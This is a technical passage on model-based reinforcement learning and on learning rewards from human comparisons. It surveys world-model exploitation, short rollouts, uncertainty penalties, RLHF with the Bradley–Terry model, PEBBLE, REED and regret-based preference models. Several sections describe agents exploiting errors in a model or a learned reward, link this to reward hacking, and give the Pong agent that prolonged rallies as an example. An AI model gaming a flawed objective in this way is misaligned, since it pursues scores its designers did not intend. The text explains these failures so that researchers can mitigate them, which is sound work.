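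J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model.

The main result is that exploitation is unavoidable whenever the set of available policies contains an open subset. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition. So does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, so limiting the agent to good policies does not prevent exploitation.

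The theorem assumes a finite number of states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, with at least two. It also assumes that neither model gives every policy the same return and that the two models rank policies differently.

The proof is based on how the return changes when the agent's action probabilities change slightly. One direction of change raises the return fastest in reality, and one raises it fastest in the model. If these directions differ at some policy, some adjustment raises the return in reality and lowers it in the model. A small step along that adjustment and a small step against it give two policies whose ranking in the model is the reverse of their ranking in reality. If the directions agree everywhere in an open region, a further argument shows that the ranking of all policies is the same in both, which the assumptions exclude.

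Part of this result follows almost directly from the definitions, since non-equivalent models must disagree about some pair of policies. The theorem further shows that the disagreement can't consist only of ties or be confined to a remote region of bad policies. It does not show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. The theorem also covers errors in the reward, so model exploitation and reward hacking share a common mathematical form.

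The theorem does not apply to an agent that chooses from a finite list of policies. Such an agent may be safe with a particular model, but nobody has found a simple condition that separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Since small reversals may not matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a version with a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order and both differences in return exceed ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

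H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

δ is again the largest transition error over all states and actions. The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's improved simulation lemma. If one policy is better than another by more than ε in the real environment but worse by more than ε in the model, the model must misjudge the value of at least one of them by more than ε. The lemma gives the horizon at which an error that large becomes possible.

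If ε = 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore makes the allowed horizon only about nine times longer.

This poor exchange depends partly on keeping ε fixed. With an effective horizon of 11, a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the largest possible return, but with a horizon of 101 it is only 1%, a much stricter requirement. If the tolerance is instead a fixed 10% of the largest possible return, the same lemma gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows almost in proportion to accuracy:

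| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With a tolerance of 1 and DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps, the guarantee holds only if the model's worst-case error is at most about nine in a million. The model is very unlikely to be that accurate for every state and action, yet DreamerV3 performs well on many tasks. An error that small is enough for safe planning, but planning can be useful with a less accurate model.

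One reason is that δ depends on the worst state and action, even if no sensible policy reaches them. If the maze model assigns probability 1 to the agent passing through one wall, δ is 1 and the safe horizon with ε = 1 is 2 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Another reason is that δ measures how much probability is misplaced, but not how far. A model that puts all its probability on the car being one millimetre from its true position has the same δ as one that puts it all on the wrong lane.

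The bound also assumes that errors combine in the most harmful way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with actual reversals in a three-state example where the largest possible return is 10. One learned model had δ = 0.81, so the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. A second model had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35. A third had an error of 0.14 and caused no reversal. These results show that the kind of error a model makes can matter more than the size of the error. They cover only policies that use the same action probabilities in every state, so a wider choice of policies could reveal larger reversals.

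### Short rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which limits compounding model errors by keeping rollouts short. MBPO picks a state from the stored real data, uses the model to simulate k steps from there under the current policy, and adds those steps to the training data for Soft Actor-Critic. Many short rollouts from different real states replace a few long ones from the start of the task. As in DreamerV3, a critic estimates the return beyond the end of each rollout.

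The first guarantee that Janner and colleagues derived for this method is strongest when the model is not used at all. Let ε_m be the model's error on the data it has seen, and ε_π the amount by which the policy has changed since the agent collected that data. Apart from a common factor, moving from no imagined steps to one improves the guarantee by ε_π/(1 − γ), because the training data reflect the new policy better, but worsens it by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is always larger. The 2ε_π comes from the proof's assumption that the model's error rises steeply as the policy changes.

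They then measured the model's error and found that it increased as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the error under the new policy, the penalty for the first imagined step becomes ε_m′/(1 − γ), so one step is worthwhile whenever ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π.

On the simulated four-legged Ant task, MBPO reached the same score after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million. Soft Actor-Critic improved only slightly when Janner and colleagues gave it as many training updates per real step as MBPO, so the model-generated data caused most of the gain. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, model rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. One-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

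Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation by comparing the predicted and real returns of a trained Hopper policy. The two were closely correlated, and in their other environments the model tended to underestimate the real return. But MBPO kept collecting real data throughout, so this does not show that short rollouts would be enough to prevent exploitation in offline learning.

Short rollouts limit what the model can contribute. They stay close to states the agent has already visited, and an agent that counts only the rewards within them becomes short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the policy considers only the immediate reward. A critic avoids this short-sightedness if its own estimates are good. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead varies rollout length with the model's uncertainty.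 This makes more use of a good model, but depends on an accurate estimate of that uncertainty.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

The five networks in PETS form an ensemble whose members tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce. PETS averages over their predictions, so an error in one network does less to inflate an action sequence's predicted reward. MBPO picks a network at random for each imagined step, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the mistakes of any one network. An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train as a single model of the same size, and its members can share a mistake. For example, if the training data never show the agent walking into a wall, all five networks may predict that it moves forward as usual.

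Offline methods often go further and subtract a penalty where the ensemble disagrees. The agent then maximises

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the approach in *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimisation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty should target uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, rather than randomness in the environment that more data would not remove.

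Suppose reaching the goal in the maze earns 10 points and each step costs 1. The real route takes 7 steps and scores 3, while the false one takes 3 steps and scores 7. If u is 1 for the step through the wall and 0 elsewhere, any λ above 4 makes the agent choose the real route. If that step instead led through an open door that no recording shows, the penalty would be the same, and the agent would ignore a shortcut that would have worked.

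MOPO's guarantee reflects this limit. Its policy can match any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small, but the guarantee doesn't cover the case where the best policy goes where uncertainty is large. The guarantee also requires u to be a valid estimate of the model's error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that practical versions estimate u with rules of thumb based on ensembles. If all the networks share a mistake, u is near zero and the penalty has almost no effect.

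MOReL, another offline method from 2020, uses a harsher rule. It changes the model so that any highly uncertain step leads to a state the agent can't leave. This stops the agent from planning a route that crosses an unknown region and returns to a known one, but it also rules out some safe routes. Penalties can still be useful outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

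### Shorter horizons and fresh data

Lowering γ gives less weight to distant predictions, which are the least reliable. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a shorter effective horizon is better when data are scarce, and the safe-horizon formula also favors a shorter horizon. But lowering γ also changes the agent's objective. If γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9 in Car Racing, a reward 60 frames ahead drops from 55% of its full weight to 0.2%, so the agent gains almost nothing by preparing for a bend that far away. Short rollouts with a critic avoid this problem because they leave γ unchanged.

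Collecting new data can remove an error rather than just limit its effect, but it requires more real interactions and may be dangerous, since the robot has to hit the wall to learn that it is solid. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that engineers need data on near-accidents in driving but can't easily collect it. They propose correcting the model with human judgements of imagined rollouts instead.

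### Objective mismatch

In ordinary training, too, an accurate transition model can be poor for planning. Lambert and Calandra explain in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the term for this problem, "objective mismatch", was introduced by researchers in model-based reinforcement learning. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs one that leads to high rewards. In Car Racing, most pixels show grass and track, so a model that draws the grass perfectly but misjudges the tyres' grip may have a lower image error than one that predicts grip well but draws the grass badly. The first model would still be much worse for driving.

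A world model with lower one-step error can be worse for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts compressed states, in TwoRoom, a simple task in which a point moves between two rooms through a door. The versions' one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. For goals 25 frames away, the more accurate versions reached the goal more often. For goals 100 frames away, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did. Success rates at this distance ranged from 14% to 80% when the planner had 150 steps.

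Every figure comes from one simple task and a single training seed, so the reversed order may not recur elsewhere. A planning score also depends on how the test defines the goal, not just on the model and planner. When Singh changed only that definition, keeping the same model, planner and 50 episodes, one version's success fell from 84% to 8%.

MuZero reduces the mismatch by training its model only on rewards, values and moves.

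### How far current world models can guide planning

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements, using robot arm tasks in Meta-World, a simulated test suite. Its world models combine image encoders trained on broad visual data with a smaller network that learns to predict how actions change the encoded image. The planner is given a picture of the target instead of a reward. It simulates several sequences of actions and favors the one that comes closest to the target in the encoder's representation.

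One test of how far ahead a transition model is reliable started from moments in successful expert demonstrations and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. A model counted as reliable if it ranked the expert's actions above at least 90% of the alternatives on average. With five-step rollouts, the models were reliable for targets 5 to 10 steps ahead, depending on the encoder, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. On recordings of a real robot, the range was 0 to 5 steps, although differences in the robot and its controls prevent a direct comparison.

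A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range, another case of objective mismatch. For V-JEPA 2.1, the best all-round encoder, training the predictor on its own outputs over five steps, instead of on single steps, extended the range from 5 to 10 steps. Training on longer rollouts gave no further improvement.

Errors in the model explain only part of this limit. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and kept the five-step rollouts. Success fell from 92% with a target five steps ahead to 41% with one twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so perfect prediction barely helped at that distance. The problem was scoring rollouts by their distance to the target. A robot may have to move its gripper away from an object before grasping it, which can increase this distance.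 When the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad actions can also end up about equally far from it.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in a two-room task, the model ranked actions reliably for targets at least 20 steps ahead, despite accumulated errors, when the rollout was long enough to reach the target. The error in the imagined state, as a share of the error from assuming that nothing moves, was 7% after one planner step and 19% after 15, which cover 75 environment steps. However, the planner imagined only 25 environment steps, while its goals were 100 steps away.

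Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the arm on sixteen tasks:

| Rollout and target | Observes after every step? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, picture of the finished task | No | 23% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task | No | 36% |
| 5 steps, picture of the finished task | Yes | 30% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task, same computation | Yes | 47% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task, six times the computation | Yes | 52% |
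| 5 steps, expert's position five steps ahead | Yes | 76% |

The best result depends on nearby targets taken from an expert completing the same episode, which a robot would not normally have. A critic like DreamerV3's might provide some of that guidance, since it estimates future reward rather than distance from a target image. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test models that learn their representation together with the task, so the limits they found may not apply to DreamerV3 or MuZero.

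World models were also useful for choosing among a few sensible actions. In another experiment, a policy trained to follow language instructions proposed eight sequences of actions, and the world model was used to choose the one that came closest to a nearby target. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On seven tasks with room to improve, the learned model achieved 82% of the perfect simulator's gain. Choosing among eight plausible options gives a planner fewer chances to find an error that makes a bad plan look good than searching through hundreds does, although the experiment did not test whether this contributed to the gain. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model because the policy rarely proposed a useful action.

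## Learning a reward from human comparisons alone

A planner with a perfect transition model still needs a way to score the futures it predicts. If the environment provides no reward, an algorithm can learn one from people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour.

### One round of questions

The standard procedure comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. For the car in Car Racing, one round would have six steps:

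1. The car drives with its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions but no rewards.
2. The program cuts the recordings into segments one to two seconds long.
3. The program chooses pairs of segments to show. It trains three versions of the learned reward on different random samples of the past answers, and picks the pairs on which they disagree most.
4. A person watches both clips and chooses one, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
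5. The program adjusts the learned reward, r̂(s, a), to fit the answers.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using r̂ in place of the environment's reward.

The car then drives again, and the new recordings provide new pairs. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, so the policy kept improving while people compared recordings. Their way of choosing pairs was crude, and in some tasks choosing them at random worked better.

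### From answers to a reward

Fitting r̂ requires an assumption about how rewards lead to answers. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total learned reward of the two segments. The probability that a person prefers the first is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)]

Only the difference between the total rewards matters. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula in different units, so a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

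Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln(1 − P₁) ]

If the person preferred the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they preferred the second, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are ½.

Suppose the totals are 3 and 2. Then P₁ = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the person prefers the first segment, the pair adds −ln 0.731 = 0.313 to the loss, and if they prefer the second, it adds −ln 0.269 = 1.313. Training raises the preferred segment's total and lowers the other. The size of the gradient for each total equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, which is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so an answer to which the model gave a high probability changes the totals little.

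A careless answer can add a lot to the loss. If the totals differ by 10, one wrong answer adds 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9 P₁ + 0.05. Then the loss from a single answer can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

Each answer applies to a whole segment, but r̂ must assign a reward to every step. If the car brakes well and then clips the grass, and the person prefers that segment anyway, the update tends to raise the reward for both. Only comparisons in which one happens without the other can separate them. Comparing single steps would avoid this problem, but people take a while to understand what is happening in a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave much more information per answer, though less per frame.

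### What comparisons leave undetermined

Many different reward functions fit the same human comparisons. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total of a k-step segment by kc, so the difference between the totals of two segments of equal length stays the same. With 25-step segments and c = 0.2, totals of 3 and 2 become 8 and 7, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is still 0.731.

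The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. It can change the goal if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. In Car Racing, adding 0.2 to every frame's reward turns the time penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1. Without discounting, a car that finishes its lap on frame 732 would score 1,073.2, while one that waits until frame 1,000 to reach the last tile would score 1,100.

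In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is never to reach the goal. In their grid worlds with episodes of varying length, learning from summed rewards failed badly until they added a correction.

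Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because ending an episode when the robot falls, for example, gives the agent information about the task even without a reward. They let the episode continue and included a penalty for falling in the true reward. The agent had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons.

Multiplying the rewards changes the predicted probabilities. For example, doubling the totals of 3 and 2 raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881. Comparisons can therefore determine the scale of the learned reward, but only relative to how consistently people answer. The scale does not affect which policy is best, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled r̂ to a fixed spread before training the policy.

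Perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order of the segments, not how much better one is than another. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a gamble that wins w or loses 10 with equal probability. A consistent person prefers winning to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to losing, whether w is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10.

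Occasional errors would help to estimate w if they followed the Bradley–Terry formula, because their frequency depends on the difference in reward. But a person would prefer the safe outcome to winning only about once in 8,100 answers if w is 9, and about once in 60,000 if w is 11, so telling the two cases apart would take a very large number of answers.

Human comparisons can also leave the discount factor unknown. If each segment has only one step, discounting doesn't change its total reward, so the comparisons fit an effective horizon of 10 steps and one of 1,000 equally well. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use one-step segments.

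People also can't judge what a clip doesn't show. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because the forces can't be seen on video.

### The 2017 experiment

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but mostly on small problems or with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the score and had contractors answer most of the queries after reading a short description of the task. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and each task needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

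On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. To measure how good the human answers were, Christiano and colleagues also used a synthetic labeller, a program that compares the true rewards of both segments and prefers the one with the higher total. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agent did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward gave earlier credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

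On the four-legged Ant robot, human labels worked much better than synthetic ones. People had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided learning better than the handwritten reward's bonus for staying upright.

The Atari games were harder, and contractors answered 5,500 queries for each game. With synthetic labels, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

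On Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human preferences clearly beat the same algorithm trained on the game's score. An untrained agent driving at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the queries for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels mean little.

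The labels covered about half of one per cent of an Atari agent's experience. The agent took 50 million steps, and the 5,500 labelled pairs of 25-step clips contained 275,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. A reward formula for a good backflip is hard to write, but a person can see which of two attempts looks more like one. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg after 800 answers, and the Enduro car learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers answered all of these queries themselves, so the results don't show how well non-experts would have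 done.

The learned reward could fail if people stopped answering too early. In a test with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept the ball in play in endless, identical rallies. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, which may be why the learned reward covered losing points but not scoring them. New answers correct a learned reward in the situations that the current policy reaches, just as new driving corrects a transition model.

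### Getting more from each answer

*PEBBLE* (2021) reduced the number of labels needed by making better use of the agent's experience. An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls over, so comparing two clips of it gives little information. Before anyone compares clips, PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the clips show more varied behaviour.

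PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever r̂ changes. It trains the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, which can reuse steps that the agent took long ago, and the rewards stored with those steps would otherwise come from earlier versions of r̂. If new answers showed that driving across the grass was bad, PEBBLE would correct the rewards for all earlier drives there without any new driving or further questions.

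In simulated walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels performed as well as Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. Its developers also taught Hopper to do a backflip using 50 labels of their own, while a 2017 experiment used 900. These numbers are only roughly comparable because different people gave the labels and judged the results.

PEBBLE still trains its reward only on the labelled segments. REED (rewards encoding environment dynamics) also uses the unlabelled experience, by training part of the reward network to predict what happens next. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. In both, the network turns a state and an action into a code. One simple layer uses this code to predict an encoding of the next state, and another uses it to predict the reward.

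The first version, called distillation, minimises

L = −cos(ŷ, sg(y))

Here ŷ is the predicted encoding of the next state, y is the actual encoding, cos measures how closely their directions agree, and sg stops gradients from passing through y. The second, contrastive version trains the network to tell the true next state from other states. In both versions, actions with similar consequences tend to get similar encodings, so a label for one action also helps the network judge the others. This matters because 50 labeled pairs of 50-step segments contain only 5,000 steps, while the simulated walker takes 500,000 during training.

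Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE and measured the agent's reward over all of training, relative to that of an agent trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means the two agents did equally well.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (distillation), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
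| Cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500. These results support that only for four-legged walking, and only with the distillation version of REED. On the other two tasks, REED closes most of the gap, which is still a large improvement. The figures for four-legged walking are also inconsistent. The abstract repeats the 83% from the 2022 REED paper and the discussion gives a range of 65–85%, but no REED result with 50 labels in the main table is above 65%.

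Handling objects took far more labels. On a Meta-World task in which a robot arm presses a button, the contrastive version raised PEBBLE's score from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels, but made no difference with 10,000. The distillation version failed because successive states in Meta-World look very similar. The network could make perfect predictions by giving every state the same encoding, but that encoding was useless because it didn't distinguish between states.

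### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers test their methods on different tasks and compare them with different alternatives, so no method is clearly the best. Much of the work is offline. *OPRIDE* (2026) focuses on choosing informative pairs from a fixed set of recordings. It scored higher than four earlier methods on four of six Meta-World tasks, including 93.3 on picking objects from a bin. On a basketball task, it scored 61.4, while the best earlier method scored 82.7.

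More labels don't guarantee a better policy. *PAWS* (2026) tests DPPO, a 2023 method, on ten Meta-World tasks. Raising the number of labels from 50 to 500 increased DPPO's average success rate only from 12.7% to 13.7%. DPPO was one of the weaker methods in the comparison, so the result doesn't apply to preference learning in general.

Some methods do without a learned reward. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put each pair of segments to several labellers and use the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. If a share p of the labellers prefer the first segment, the estimated difference in value is

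D = ln[p / (1 − p)]

With p = 0.731, D is 1. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to D, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. This method avoids errors from fitting a separate reward network, but asking each question repeatedly takes more human time. The formula gives an infinite difference when all the labellers agree, so a working program has to cap it.

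Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on simulated robots and on a language model. It beat three other methods in most settings, by a larger margin on longer tasks. All three also work without a learned reward, so the results don't show whether SP3O is better than PEBBLE.

### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Using the Bradley–Terry model requires an assumption about what people add up when they compare two segments. Christiano and colleagues assumed it is the reward received within each segment. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider how good the agent's decisions were and where those decisions left it.

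One example shows two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because only the second includes any damage. Yet most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

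regret = V*(start) − [total reward + V*(end)]

V* is the return the best policy would get from a given state. Suppose the first car starts in a state worth 100, receives no reward, and ends in a state worth −100. Its regret is 100 − (0 − 100) = 200. Suppose the second car starts in a state worth 95, loses 5 for the scrape, and ends in a state worth 100. Its regret is 95 − (−5 + 100) = 0. The car with lower regret is predicted to be more likely to be preferred, with a probability that depends on the difference in regret. When luck affects the outcome, the definition uses the expected return of each action, so someone who buys a bad lottery ticket has positive regret even if they win.

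Under this assumption, comparisons can determine some things about the reward that they could not if people compared summed rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. If adding a constant to the reward at every step changes which actions are best, it also changes the regret of those actions, and therefore people's answers.

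Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people with a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The player gains 50 points for reaching the destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a point or two on most other moves. Participants learned the rules as gains and losses in dollars, played the game, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

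Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer the person chose, and a loss of 0.62 means about 54%. The improvement is real but small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. When pairs had the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, which is more direct evidence for the regret model.

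The difference mattered most when labels were scarce. With fewer than about 100 human labels, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random behaviour.

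Regret is hard to use in practice because calculating V* for each candidate reward takes a lot of computation. Knox and colleagues approximated it using precomputed policies, and only for simple rewards in a small grid. The theory also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, and Assmus and colleagues object that they often can't. In their alternative, people add up the reward in the clip and then estimate how well the current policy would do from the final state. An observer can then prefer a robot that is moving towards its goal without knowing the best way to get there.

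What people compare may also depend on the instructions. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which encourages them to compare summed rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest designing the questions so that people's answers fit the learning method better, an idea that *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up. The two assumptions agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the difference in regret then equals the difference in total reward.

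*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks why the summed-reward assumption works so well in practice if people actually use regret. In that case, the function fitted to their answers is not the reward but the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q* is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. If the advantage function is exact, an agent that mistakenly maximises it as a reward still chooses the best actions, and it gets immediate feedback on each decision. But equal-length comparisons still don't determine the constant added to every value, and if the fitted values are slightly too high, the agent may gain by delaying the end of an episode.

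### The agent still has to act

Comparisons can replace the environmental reward, but the agent still has to produce the behaviour that people compare and then practise under the learned reward. The Enduro car needed 4 million frames, in addition to 1,300 comparisons, to learn to keep level with the traffic. The walker in the REED experiments trained for 500,000 steps with either 50 or 500 labels.

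Offline methods avoid new interactions with the environment. A learned transition model can also reduce the number needed by generating segments and simulating experience to train the policy, as in MoP-RL.

Comparisons also don't guarantee that the agent will find good behaviour. People can reward partial progress, as they did on Enduro, but they can't prefer a backflip until a clip shows the start of one.

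### Who answers the questions

Most published label counts come from synthetic labellers rather than people:

| Work | Behaviour | Labels | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 per task | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | The researchers |
| *PEBBLE* | Simulated walking | 1,400 | A program |
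| *PEBBLE* | Backflip | 50 | The researchers |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walking and running | 50 or 500 per task | A program |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Handling objects | 2,500 or 10,000 per task | A program |
| Knox and colleagues | Delivery game | 1,812 | 50 online participants |

A program used in place of people can label comparisons instantly and at almost no cost, and it lets researchers repeat an experiment ten times under the same conditions. This practice is still common. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which studies preferences accompanied by reasons, used 2,000 synthetic labels for each of its three Meta-World training tasks.

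However, a synthetic labeller works only for tasks that already have a reward, while the method is meant for tasks that have none. In its simplest form, it also makes none of the errors that people make when they get tired, miss a detail or change their minds. Metcalf and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by adding versions that still start from the true reward but skip 10% of the queries, give the wrong answer to 10%, or call a tie when the totals are close.

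The usual synthetic labeller also compares summed rewards, just as the learning method assumes. Experiments with one can show how efficiently a method recovers a reward when that assumption is correct, but they can't test whether people answer that way.

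## How a reward learned from people fails

An error in a learned reward can come from the people who answer the queries, or from the model that generalises their answers to behaviour nobody compared. The error then affects the policy, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that scores highly only by mistake.

### Wrong, divided and uninformed answers

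An earlier survey by Casper and colleagues, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), describes the people who give feedback as inconsistent and non-expert. The survey treats this as a fundamental limit of the method that better engineering would not remove.

Even random slips distort the learned reward. If a careful person would prefer the first segment with probability P, and the actual person presses the wrong key with probability e, the first segment wins with probability

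P′ = e + (1 − 2e) P

With e = 0.1, a true difference of 1 in total reward gives P′ = 0.685 instead of 0.731, and a method that ignores slips infers a difference of 0.78. For a true difference of 5, it infers only 2.14, because P′ can never exceed 0.9. Serious faults therefore look too mild compared with small ones. Suppose a crash lowers the total reward by 5 and a jerky turn lowers it by 1, and people compare clips containing one fault with clips of clean driving. Three jerky turns are better than a crash, but their learned penalty is 2.33 and the crash's is 2.14, so the car would crash to avoid making the three turns. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers corrects this distortion if the assumed error rate is right.

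Slips also make each answer less informative. When two segments are close in value, the number of answers needed to tell which is better grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the slip rate. If fatigue raises a person's slip rate from 10% to 30%, reaching the same precision takes about four times as many answers.

A learned reward can also hide disagreement between people. If 60% of passengers prefer the faster of two drives and 40% prefer the smoother one, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A group in which everyone slightly prefers the faster drive would produce the same number, so the learned reward doesn't show that 40% of passengers would be dissatisfied with the faster drive.

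Sometimes no reward fits people's answers. For example, three passengers might rank three drives A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To fit these answers, A would have to be worth 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three drives the same reward, although every passenger has a clear favourite.

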